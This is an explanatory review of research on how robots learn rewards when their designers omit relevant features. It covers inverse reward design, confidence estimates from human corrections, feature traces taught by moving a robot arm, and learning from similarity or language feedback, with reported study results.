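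Omitting a feature that matters is not always disastrous. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once someone optimises it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where optimising a proxy takes the real goal to its maximum, leaves it below the maximum, or drives it to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the last case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance which case applies. For a robot with a narrow task, an engineer may be able to check some of the conditions that determine the case, such as whether two features compete on a particular table.

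### Keeping things constant, or changing the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In one, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy correctly values the listed attributes with the others at their present levels, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the robot has to avoid changing things that nobody has described to it, which they acknowledge is difficult.

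The other approach is for the person to replace the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. This approach therefore assumes an efficient robot, which doesn't waste resources and lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one. The person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, lets the robot make a small change, and then updates the list. This is guaranteed to help as long as the robot works slowly enough and some listed attribute is still more sensitive than every omitted one.

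In the recommender's starting state, a unit of resources spent on revenue or engagement adds seven times as much utility as a unit spent on diversity or well-being, so the original proxy is the right one to start with. When all four attributes reach 5, a unit of resources adds the same utility whichever attribute it is spent on, and the designers should stop the system.

Combining the remedies works better still. If the person always lists the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best possible state. This requires the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those not listed. The remedies therefore help when a robot can handle only a few features at a time, but not when the person has overlooked a feature completely. The robot must also not interfere with the person's ability to change its reward.

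### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also be cautious about what its designer may have overlooked. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. For example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward doesn't account for it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it later encounters some.

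Their method treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environment she was considering:

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the vector of feature totals that the robot collects on average when it optimises the written reward in that training environment, and β measures how good a designer Alice is assumed to be. There is no lava in training, so the lava entry of φ̃ is 0, and so is its product with any weight. Alice's reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about the lava weight as it was before, even if she wrote down a number for it.

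The planner then considers many plausible sets of weights and chooses the trajectory with the highest worst-case score. Suppose an engineer tests the coffee robot on a table without a laptop, using a reward of −1 per metre of path and 0 for being over a laptop. On a new table, the robot can go straight over a laptop, which takes 1 metre, or around it, which takes 2. If it follows the written reward literally, it goes straight, because that path scores −1 and the detour scores −2. If the planner instead considers laptop weights of −5, 0 and 5 plausible, the straight path scores −6 in the worst case and the detour still scores −2, so the robot goes around.

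This depends on where each feature's zero is set. If the engineer recorded the laptop feature as 0 over the laptop and −1 elsewhere, the worst case would be −1 for the straight path and −7 for the detour, and a cautious planner would move the cup over the laptop. The planner therefore needs a reference point. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring features relative to their average values in training, so that the planner treats familiar situations as safe.

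They tested the method in gridworlds, where the training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell:

- In the simplest test, the robot had a separate feature for each type of terrain, including lava. It avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally.
- In another test, it had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The robot preferred the target on which both sensors agreed, and again entered lava less often.
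- In a harder test, it had no lava feature, only 50 raw numbers per cell whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot still mostly avoided lava.
- In the hardest test, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward used those labels. All the methods did much worse. The literal robot failed more often because there was a good chance that the classifier had labelled at least one lava cell as target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a nonlinear transformation of the raw numbers.

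The third test shows that the method can work even if nobody thinks of lava. But the features must differ between lava and familiar terrain, and some weighted sum of them must come close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method would probably fail if the features were each cell's red, green and blue values, because no linear reward on those values is likely to match what Alice wants. Similarly, if the coffee robot's list contains only table height and uprightness, a path over the laptop can have exactly the same features as one around it. Every set of weights then gives both paths the same score, so caution can't help the robot choose between them.

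*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) doesn't require the true reward to be linear, but the true reward must still be among those the robot considers. The cautious planner also avoids anything unfamiliar, including things Alice would like, such as a large pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that a robot will need to ask the designer more questions in such cases. They simulated the designers, and their model treats mistakes in reward design as random rather than systematic.

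### Noticing that no feature fits

Inverse reward design assumes a value for how reliable the designer is. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate how consistent a person's input is with the feature list, and treat poor consistency as a warning. They add a parameter β to the maximum-entropy formula:

P(τ | w, β) = exp(β w·φ(τ)) / Z(w, β)

At β = 0, the formula describes someone who chooses trajectories at random. As β rises, that person more reliably chooses the best trajectory for the weights w. Doubling the weights and halving β gives the same predictions, so β has a definite meaning only if the weights have a fixed length, here 1.

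Suppose a person can choose between two paths and picks the one that scores 2 points higher under some set of weights. The predicted probability of that choice is 0.5 if β is 0 and 0.88 if β is 1, so the choice is evidence for a high β. If the person picks the lower-scoring path instead, raising β from 0 to 1 lowers the predicted probability from 0.5 to 0.12, so the choice is evidence for a low β. If β is low for every set of weights, the listed features do not explain what the person is doing. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's situational confidence.

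In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The learner had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. It compared 19 sets of weights, each with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

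| What people tried to do | Feature on the list? | What the learner inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Avoid their own body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| Avoid their own body, from another starting position | No | High confidence, for some demonstrations, that they were avoiding the laptop |
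| Stay close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 |

In the third case, some people's demonstrations kept the cup away from the laptop as well as from their body. Avoiding the laptop was the wrong explanation for these paths but fitted them well, so the learner gave no warning. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations produced low confidence. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence in the laptop explanation was lower than when people were actually avoiding the laptop, but still slightly higher than for the alternatives.

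### Learning less from a puzzling push

A push gives the robot much less information than a full demonstration, and the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore use a faster estimate for corrections. They calculate the smallest push, u*, that would have changed the listed features as much as the person's actual push, u:

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. The 2020 version also includes a constant for how much the person dislikes effort. Suppose the robot has only a table-height feature, and someone pushes it with a force of 3 downwards and 4 sideways. A downward push of 3 alone would have changed the height just as much, so the difference in the denominator is 25 − 9 = 16. If the sideways force is only 1, the difference is 10 − 9 = 1 and the estimate of β is 16 times as high. A large sideways force suggests that the person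 wasn't trying to change the height.

The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns a feature on its list. When this probability is near 1, it updates its weights as usual, and when it is near 0, it leaves them almost unchanged. To see what values β takes, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated β with different features on the robot's list and found that it was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person meant to correct. When the list didn't include that feature, the pushes still changed the listed features noticeably, so a robot that learns from every push learns preferences that people don't have.

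A study with 12 participants then compared the two ways of learning. In some tasks the robot had the feature that people were asked to correct, and in others it didn't. When the feature was missing, the behaviour of the robot that estimated β was significantly closer to the ideal in feature space, but there was no significant difference when the feature was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

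The method prevents a robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction, but it doesn't teach the robot the right one. A robot with no feature for the angle of the cup no longer changes its height when people try to straighten the cup, but it still carries the cup at the wrong angle. Ignoring a correction could also be dangerous if the missing feature is the distance to someone's body. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask when its confidence is low.

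### A missing feature or a clumsy person?

A robot can't tell from low confidence alone what caused it. Among demonstrations of avoiding the laptop, the best single one gave a β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. The feature list was complete, so the drop came from clumsy demonstrations. In the table task, people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path under the robot's feature went down to the table immediately. People may have been doing exactly what they wanted, with a feature that measured it badly. Bobu and colleagues add that the robot can't use β to tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

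More input, if it is varied, can help distinguish clumsiness from a missing feature, because a clumsy person's errors should partly cancel out while the effect of a missing feature persists. Another approach is to assume that the people are competent. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, an ordinary learner may infer that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice 25 per cent of the time.

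The method first learns the best reward it can from the recorded data, then holds it fixed and finds the smallest adjustments, different for each patient, that make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing. In a simulated navigation task, a hidden variable determined whether the expert turned left or right at one point. The ordinary learner correctly predicted only 68 per cent of actions near the turn, but almost every action elsewhere. With the adjustments, accuracy near the turn rose to 99.6 per cent. The average adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden variable and 2.7 with two that controlled separate turns.

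They also applied the method to intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure. When the learner had only the time of each decision, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding weakly predictive variables barely changed it, but adding all 14 recorded clinical variables reduced it to 5.6. An engineer could use such comparisons to judge whether new features matter, and the location of the adjustments suggests where to look for a missing feature. But if the doctors made mistakes, the method would count those as missing information too.

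These methods can show that something is missing, but they don't supply the feature. The targeted queries that Merker and colleagues proposed in 2026 also start from a list of candidate features and cover those that people have not demonstrated clearly.

### Would a neural network find the missing quantity?

A network that reads the raw state may be able to represent a feature its designer never thought of. If the state includes the positions of the hand and the person, the network can compute the distance between them. With enough demonstrations, it could in principle learn to avoid the person, which the coffee robot with the short feature list can't learn from any number of corrections.

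But a network that can represent a quantity may still fail to learn it. Bobu and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that the network needs a large and varied set of demonstrations to rule out wrong rewards. If every demonstration that avoids the person also avoids the laptop, the network can confuse the two, just as the learner with three features did. The network would then have chosen the wrong explanation even though it could represent the right one, which the learner with three features could not.

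A network can also lack the necessary input. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. A network that received positions but not whether the cup was open learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two networks that also received this information had almost no error with the closed cup. Similarly, Tien and colleagues' feeding robot spilled food when its reward model had no information about the food.

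A network's flexibility also makes the failure harder to notice. With three features, a robot may be unable to explain a person's behaviour, and its low confidence is then a warning. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues say that a more expressive model can often fit some explanation to a single demonstration, so a misunderstood preference looks like slight noise. Ruling out every wrong explanation takes many varied demonstrations. They suggest that a robot could start with a simple model and, when its confidence is low, switch to a more expressive one, which needs more data and computation. Alternatively, the person could teach the robot the missing feature directly.

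## Can people teach a feature that nobody wrote down?

In 2021, Bobu and colleagues proposed Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a way to teach a robot a missing feature. The person teaches the feature with movements made only for that purpose. The robot then learns how much the feature matters from ordinary corrections or demonstrations. The first version adds a feature to an existing list, and in 2022 Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with an empty list.

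### Showing a feature by moving the arm

Bobu and colleagues considered asking people to give the feature's value for each of many arm positions. They rejected this because the robot would need a very large number of labels, and people are unreliable at putting exact numbers on what they want.

Their alternative is the feature trace, a sequence of states in which the person steadily decreases the feature's value. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The person then gives a few more traces, starting at other heights and moving in other directions. To teach that a cup should be upright, the person starts with the cup upside down and turns it the right way up. Traces therefore give the robot information about states that a good demonstration would avoid.

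A trace ranks its states by feature value without assigning them numbers. The average trace in the experiments had 31 states. The earlier state in any pair should have the higher feature value, so a trace of this length gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten give 4,650. These pairs are far from independent, since the 30 comparisons between neighbouring states in each trace imply all the others.

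A neural network with two layers of 64 units learns to map a state to a feature value. The Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these values instead of rewards, gives P(s > s′), the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′.

For each ordered pair, the ordering loss is −log P(s > s′), where s is the earlier state. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both states the same value, 0.13 if it gives s a value 2 higher than s′, and 2.13 if it gives s a value 2 lower. Training reduces the total loss, so the network learns to give later states in each trace lower values.

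The ordering loss only compares states within the same trace. One trace could run from 10 down to 8 and another from 3 down to 0 without breaking any ordering, even though both start above the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore add an equivalence loss, which treats the starting states of all traces as equal and does the same for the end states:

equivalence loss = −log P(s > s′) − log P(s′ > s)

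This is lowest, at 1.39, when the two values are the same, and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Ten traces give only 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states, so the 4,650 ordered pairs could easily outweigh them. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues add extra copies of the equivalence pairs and multiply their loss by 10. They also rescale each feature to a common range, so that the weights in the reward reflect the features' relative importance.

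A person who can't start at the feature's highest value, or end at its lowest, can give a percentage instead. Traces don't show how quickly the feature should fall between the start and the end. A feature that drops sharply in the first 5 centimetres and one that declines evenly over 30 have the same ordering. The difference matters in a weighted sum because it affects how much distance from the laptop the robot gives up for another feature.

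### Giving the new feature a weight

Kaufmann and colleagues classify feature traces as a purely supplementary form of feedback. The robot learns from the traces what closeness to the laptop is, but it needs another kind of input to learn whether the person wants more or less of it.

In the online version, this input is the correction that revealed the problem. Suppose the coffee robot's list contains only table height and uprightness, and the person pushes the arm away from the laptop:

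1. The robot estimates how well its features explain the push. If its confidence is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
2. If its confidence is below the threshold, it stops and asks for traces of the missing feature.
3. It learns the feature and adds it to the list with a weight of 0.
4. It goes back to the original push and updates the new feature's weight. If closeness to the laptop adds up to 6 along the planned path and 2 along the path after the push, a step size of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2.
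5. It plans a new path that avoids the laptop. The arm goes back to where it was before the person gave the traces and continues along this path.

Only the new feature's weight changes, so the robot doesn't treat the push as a correction to table height. The method assumes people know what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable just after they pushed the arm. It also relies on the confidence estimate, so a clumsy push could lead the robot to ask for a feature it doesn't need.

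The offline version starts with no features. The person teaches each relevant feature with a separate set of traces, then gives a few demonstrations of the whole task. Maximum-entropy IRL finds the feature weights from those demonstrations, just as it would if an engineer had written the features.

### How good are the taught features?

Bobu and colleagues first tested six features on a physical arm with seven joints. The teacher was an expert, meaning someone who knew how the algorithm worked:

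- the height of the hand above the table
- how upright the cup was
- closeness to a laptop, within 30 centimetres
- closeness to a laptop that stood somewhere new in the test
- closeness to a person, with more room in front of them than at their sides
- being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them.

The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the new laptop position and the two objects. Bobu and colleagues then compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The taught features were much more accurate than untrained networks, and more traces improved them further. Four traces were enough for table height and for the laptop in its usual place. With ten, the feature for the two objects had roughly the right shape but missed the finer structure.

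They also recruited 12 people who didn't know the method. All were between 18 and 30 years old and had a technical background, and 11 were men. Because of the pandemic, the participants dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of moving a real one. They watched an instruction video, read a manual, practised on one feature and saw what they had done wrong. Each then taught table height, closeness to the laptop and closeness to the person, using ten traces per feature.

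The participants' features were far closer to the experts' than to those of untrained networks. The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but the study was small, so this is weak evidence that they teach equally well. Bobu and colleagues don't claim that they do. Several participants knew which traces they wanted to give but found it frustrating to make them with a mouse.

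The researchers told the participants which feature to teach, so the study doesn't show that people can identify a missing feature by themselves. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested features that people know only implicitly, as someone correcting a robot at home might.

### Do taught features lead to a better reward?

Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL, which learned a neural-network reward from demonstrations. In the online tests, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and was missing a third. Deep IRL also received the two known features, and the researchers chose its demonstrations to be as informative as possible. It also had more data, with about 610 states in its ten demonstrations compared with about 310 in FERL's ten traces.

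In the offline tests, the true reward depended on one, two or three features, and neither learner started with any. For the hardest task, FERL received 30 traces and three demonstrations (about 1,120 states), while deep IRL received 30 demonstrations (about 1,920 states).

Bobu and colleagues then repeated both comparisons using the features the 12 participants had taught in the simulator. Deep IRL still used expert demonstrations from the physical arm.

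| Features taught | Teacher | FERL's reward error, compared with deep IRL | FERL's behaviour, compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing one | Expert | Significantly lower | Significantly better |
| The missing one | Participants | Significantly lower | Not tested |
| All | Expert | Significantly lower | No significant difference over the three tasks |
| All | Participants | No significant difference | Not tested |

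The first row is the strongest evidence for FERL. FERL's reward error was lower than deep IRL's with every amount of data, and it fell steadily as the expert gave more traces. Deep IRL's error showed no such trend and depended heavily on which demonstrations it received. Paths planned with FERL's reward also scored better on the true reward.

The evidence on behaviour is weaker when the expert taught every feature. In the task with only one feature, table height, deep IRL planned paths as well as FERL did. When Bobu and colleagues repeated the analysis without this task, FERL had a significant advantage in the other two. That is plausible, since table height is very easy to learn, but they dropped the task after seeing the first result.

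In the last row, where the whole reward depended on features taught by the participants, FERL had no reliable advantage. Bobu and colleagues point out that deep IRL had expert data from a real arm, while the participants had to judge three-dimensional distances on a flat screen. They expect better results from people who move a real arm, but haven't tested this. However, an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so no participant taught a complete reward.

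A rough calculation suggests why one noisy feature helped and a complete set of taught features did not. Suppose all features have equal weight and vary equally, and each taught feature has an independent error of the same size. When one of two features is exact, only half of the reward contains errors, so the error is half as large relative to the variation in the reward as when people have taught every feature. Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong feature may make the reward worse, and that a robot needs some way to reject one. They suggest checking whether the new feature explains the person's corrections, or showing the person what the robot has learned.

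They also tested linear rewards built on one to ten random features, each the output of an untrained neural network. These rewards were consistently less accurate than those from deep IRL. So a weighted sum gave no advantage by itself, and FERL's lower error came from the features people had taught. The experiments don't show whether linearity also helped, because none of them used a nonlinear reward on the taught features.

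### Someone still has to choose the inputs

An engineer who uses FERL doesn't have to write the feature but must choose the feature network's inputs. Bobu and colleagues could have given it 97 numbers: seven joint angles, 27 coordinates for joints and objects, and 63 numbers for joint orientations. Many of these carry the same information in different forms and change together when the arm moves. With so few traces, the network often relied on an input that happened to change along with the right one.

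They reduced the state to the 36 numbers for positions and the hand's orientation, but the problem remained for two of the six features, closeness to the person and closeness to the laptop in its new position. In the main experiments, they therefore gave each network only the positions or only the orientation, depending on the feature. The feature for the two objects improved when they reduced its input further, to the nine coordinates of the hand and the objects. To make these choices, someone has to know roughly what the feature depends on, which is part of what the network is supposed to learn from the traces.

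They also tried to automate the choice. A program used half the traces to train one network on positions and another on orientation, then kept the one that better predicted the order of states in the other half. It chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. This solved the problem on average but made the results less consistent, because the feature got worse whenever the program chose wrongly.

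More traces of the same kind don't always help, as the example of the cup beside the laptop shows. Ngui and colleagues therefore also teach by moving the laptop instead of the arm. They collect the traces in extended reality, where the person can hold a virtual arm over the laptop without risking real equipment. The person can also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that its contents matter. They plan to study how other people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

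Some features are hard to show with either kind of trace. Bobu and colleagues give the example of comfort, since someone may know that a robot makes them uncomfortable but not which movement would steadily reduce the discomfort. Slowing down near objects may also be hard to teach well. A strict limit, such as a line the robot must never cross, is hard to show because its value changes all at once.

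### A test by other researchers

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) compares FERL with its own method, which needs no features. The method trains three neural networks and averages the rewards they output. For each demonstration or correction, a program makes slightly altered copies of the person's movement, and the networks learn to give the original a higher reward than the copies. They also learn to give each correction a higher reward than the motion it replaced.

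A program, instead of a person, taught a physical robot arm with six joints. In each of three tasks, the arm had to reach a goal and meet one other requirement: staying close to the table, avoiding a laptop, or keeping a cup upright. The true reward therefore depended on two features, distance to the goal and one for the other requirement. The robot was given both features, only distance to the goal, or neither. Mehta and Losey's method fed any features it was given to its networks as extra inputs.

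Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. According to the description of the procedure, FERL also received ten traces for each missing feature, though the discussion of the results mentions only four interactions for learning it. Mehta and Losey measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost by following its learned path instead of the best one. The table shows which method had significantly lower regret after all 20 inputs:

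| Features the robot knew | Table | Laptop | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No significant difference | FERL | FERL |
| Distance to the goal | Mehta and Losey's method | Mehta and Losey's method | Mehta and Losey's method |
| Neither | Mehta and Losey's method | Mehta and Losey's method | Mehta and Losey's method |

When both features are known, nobody has to teach FERL a feature, and it is a linear reward on correct features. In that form it won two of the three tasks. When it had to learn features from traces, it lost in all six cases, even though it had received extra input.

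This seems to conflict with Bobu and colleagues' results for a single missing feature, but the two studies compared FERL with different methods. Deep IRL learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's networks learned from a series of corrections and by comparing them with worse movements. Mehta and Losey also measured regret, which shows how well the robot performs the task it has just learned, while Bobu and colleagues checked the reward across the arm's whole reach. A reward could do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Both groups tested their own methods, and Mehta and Losey's teacher was a program. Even so, their study is the best evidence that a robot without taught features can do better than one that has them.

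In another experiment by Mehta and Losey, the featureless method learned from two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. Its regret was not significantly different from that of a linear learner that knew all the features. They also confirmed that a missing feature can make additional feedback harmful. They simulated 500 people who cared about three features and taught a linear learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons. This learner beat the featureless method when it had all three features, but when it had only two, it got worse with more comparisons because it treated choices about the missing feature as choices about the other two.

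### Learning features from preferences

People can also provide features without demonstrating each one. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, started with four hand-written features for a simulated car: lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. They then added a fifth, a neural network trained on a driver's choices between pairs of trajectories, and kept the reward as a weighted sum of the features.

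Each of 15 licensed drivers made 100 choices for training and 75 for testing. Adding the fifth, learned feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 per cent. With only the hand-written features, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers, but with the fifth feature they varied more from person to person. The one driver whose predictions did not improve had made the most predictable choices before Katz and colleagues added the feature. They found that the new trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions for every driver except this one, so an extra learned feature can damage a reward that was already good.

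The fifth feature is also harder to interpret than one a person taught separately. For most drivers, it combined speed, heading and avoiding the other car in a single number. That number could not reflect whether the other car was ahead or behind, because the feature's input contained only the distance between the two cars. When Katz and colleagues added an input that showed whether the gap was growing, one driver's feature began to favour being ahead, but some other drivers' features did not.

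### Asking what looks similar

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) ask people which two of three trajectories are most similar, because preferences about a task reveal little about features that don't matter in it. Two paths may look very different but both keep the cup close to the table and away from the laptop, and someone who cares about those features would pick them as similar. A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers. Training moves the similar pair's lists closer together and the third list further away, until the distance to the third exceeds the distance within the pair by a set margin. A second network then learns each person's reward from that person's preferences.

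People can teach a feature by answering similarity questions, without naming it or knowing how to isolate it, but the method needs many answers. In a simulated arm task where each trajectory contained 2,037 numbers, the basic version predicted preferences no better than chance after 100 questions. After 1,000, it did better than every alternative tested. An untrained network was often a better starting point than one trained on preferences for other tasks, probably because the trained network had learned misleading correlations.

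Ten people then answered 100 similarity questions each about a task with two features. A network trained on all their answers was twice as good as an untrained one at recovering those features. It also helped predict the preferences of someone whose similarity answers it had not been trained on, so a group could share the work. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to decide which trajectories were most similar when the two features suggested different answers. The study did not measure the behaviour that would result from the predicted preferences.

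### Features that depend on the situation

A person may want the robot to stay away from the laptop only when the cup is full. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) teach such conditions by adjusting an existing feature. A network takes the distance to the laptop and the rest of the state, and outputs a new value that can depend on how full the cup is. People train the network by comparing pairs of states and saying in which one the robot better respects the feature, or that there is no difference. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted features, so people can change the weights without teaching the condition again.

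In simulation, this method needed a tenth as many preferences as competing methods to reach the same accuracy. It still made mistakes. For example, the learned feature varied with distance to the stove even when the stove was off and distance should not have mattered. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues explain that randomly chosen comparisons can miss important situations.

They also ran a study in which 12 people taught a simulated robot how the distance it kept from a person and from a stove should depend on the situation. Participants rated the adjusted features significantly higher than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 comparisons. For the distance to a person, six participants wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five different variations, so a single rule written by an engineer would have been wrong for many of them. But the method can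 only adjust a feature already on the list, and the ratings measure participants' opinions of the learned features, not how a robot would behave.

### From coordinates to camera images

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method and the 2026 method of moving objects both still use positions and object properties as input. A robot in a home would first have to extract these from its cameras. Bobu and colleagues said in 2022 that FERL would need more work before it could learn from images, where correlated inputs are likely to be a bigger problem.

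In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) work directly from video. They start with a vision network that others have trained on large image collections. People rank videos of the robot, and the researchers use these rankings to adjust the network until it gives similar outputs for videos that people value similarly. The reward then measures how closely the network's output for the robot's video matches its output for preferred behaviour.

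In one of three tests on a physical arm, the robot at first picked up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, which could crush them. After training on the new reward, it held the bag by the edges, as the person wanted. Tian and colleagues built a reward from 20 human rankings and used it to rank many more videos automatically, which they report cut the number of human rankings needed to a fifth. This reduction matters because collecting 200 rankings for a single task took them about a day. But the vision network's output has no separate feature for squeezing the bag, so a person can't inspect or change its weight the way they could with a feature taught by traces.

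## Can people name the relevant features in words?

A person can tell the coffee robot to avoid the laptop in one sentence, while teaching it the same feature by moving its arm takes several traces. But the sentence contains no measurements, so the robot still needs a way to compute the feature. The person also has to know what matters and remember to mention it.

### Saying why one option is better

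When a person chooses between two options, the learner finds out which one they prefer but not why. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also ask the person for the reason. In their main example, mushroom foraging, each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. The learner scores each feature and takes a weighted sum of the scores.

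The person first says which of two mushrooms is better overall, and then which has the better colour, the better smell and so on. The learner fits both kinds of answer with the Bradley-Terry formula by minimising a joint loss:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on single features

β sets the balance between the two terms, and 0.5 worked best. The method depends on the reward being a sum, because the second term requires a separate score for each feature.

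The person also says which features decided their choice between the two mushrooms. The learner assumes that the other features didn't matter for this pair. For each combination of those other features, it swaps their values between the mushrooms, keeps the person's answer, and adds the result as a new comparison. If the person mentions one feature and the mushrooms differ in all six, a single answer produces 31 extra comparisons.

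Swaps can separate features that always change together. Suppose a colleague is again sitting right at the laptop, and the person compares a path that stays 60 centimetres from both with one that passes 10 centimetres from both. They choose the first path and say it is better because it is further from the laptop. The learner then swaps the two paths' distances to the colleague. The first path is now 60 centimetres from the laptop and 10 from the colleague, and the second is 10 from the laptop and 60 from the colleague. The learner records that the person prefers the first path in this pair too, although they never saw it. Across the two pairs, the evidence about the colleague cancels out, so the learner gives distance to the colleague a weight of 0.

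That is correct if the person didn't care about the colleague. If they cared about both and mentioned only the laptop, the learner has generated false evidence that the robot may pass 10 centimetres from someone to protect a computer. Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair. They consider this more cautious than trying every possible value, but it wouldn't prevent this mistake.

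The first test used a program that answered every question perfectly. The full method reached an accurate reward with the fewest examples, and plain comparisons needed the most. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward, which makes sense because the learner then has five features to swap. Removing either the swaps or the feature-by-feature answers made the results slightly worse.

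A second task, about booking flights, used sentences that real people had written about their preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 picked the relevant features for each sentence from a fixed set of eight. The full method again beat plain comparisons.

Finally, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people for the mushroom task and split them into three groups of 12. The full method again did best. People who compared mushrooms feature by feature found the task harder and took longer than those who gave plain comparisons. Those who also described the important features did not, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. Participants were given the reward functions to apply, so the study shows that people can report features they have just read about, which is easier than working out their own reasons. The learner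 only had to pick the best mushroom, so the experiments don't test what happens when a policy optimises the reward over many steps.

### Tying a reason to part of a network

This approach needs a list of named features to begin with. ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues developed for objects whose size and colour always match, does not. A network turns each trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ), and a fixed language model turns the task description and the person's reason into two more vectors, t and q. The reward is φ(τ)·t, and the reason splits it into two parts:

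reason part = (φ(τ)·q)(q·t) / ‖q‖²

remainder = φ(τ)·t − reason part

Training adjusts the network so that the reason part alone predicts the person's choice. In the strict version, training also makes the remainder equal for the two trajectories in each pair. A further penalty keeps the reason part from accounting for the whole reward.

For example, let q be (1, 0) and t be (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that partway through training, the network gives (2, 3) for picking up a large red cube and (1, 0) for picking up a small blue one. The large cube scores 1.6 on the reason part and 1.8 on the remainder, and the small one scores 0.8 and 0. The right cube scores higher overall, but mainly because of the remainder. If the remainder responds to the colour red, swapping the colours gives the large blue cube a total of 1.6 and the small red one 2.6, so the wrong cube scores higher. The strict version penalises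 the original gap of 1.8 between the remainders. Once training has closed that gap, the learner's choice no longer depends on the remainder.

The equations alone don't stop the network from storing colour in the reason part. If every large cube were red, colour stored there would also predict the choices perfectly. Hwang and colleagues therefore trained the network on several tasks at once and gave the same reason, "the cube is larger", for all of them. The larger cube was always red in the picking task and always blue in the placing task, so only size could explain the choices in both.

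They then reversed the colours. They did the same with the background colour in another pair of tasks, where a robot pushes a puck and that colour had matched the preferences during training. The table shows the share of comparisons each reward model ranked correctly after the reversal. The cube results are for the strict version, and the puck results are for a looser one, in which the reason part only has to differ more than the remainder does.

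| Test after the reversal | Comparisons from one task | Comparisons from several tasks | Several tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the larger cube, object data as input | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Picking the larger cube, camera images as input | 17% | 17% | 71% |
| Pushing a puck | 23% | 37% | 79% |
| Pushing a puck past a wall | 11% | 23% | 90% |

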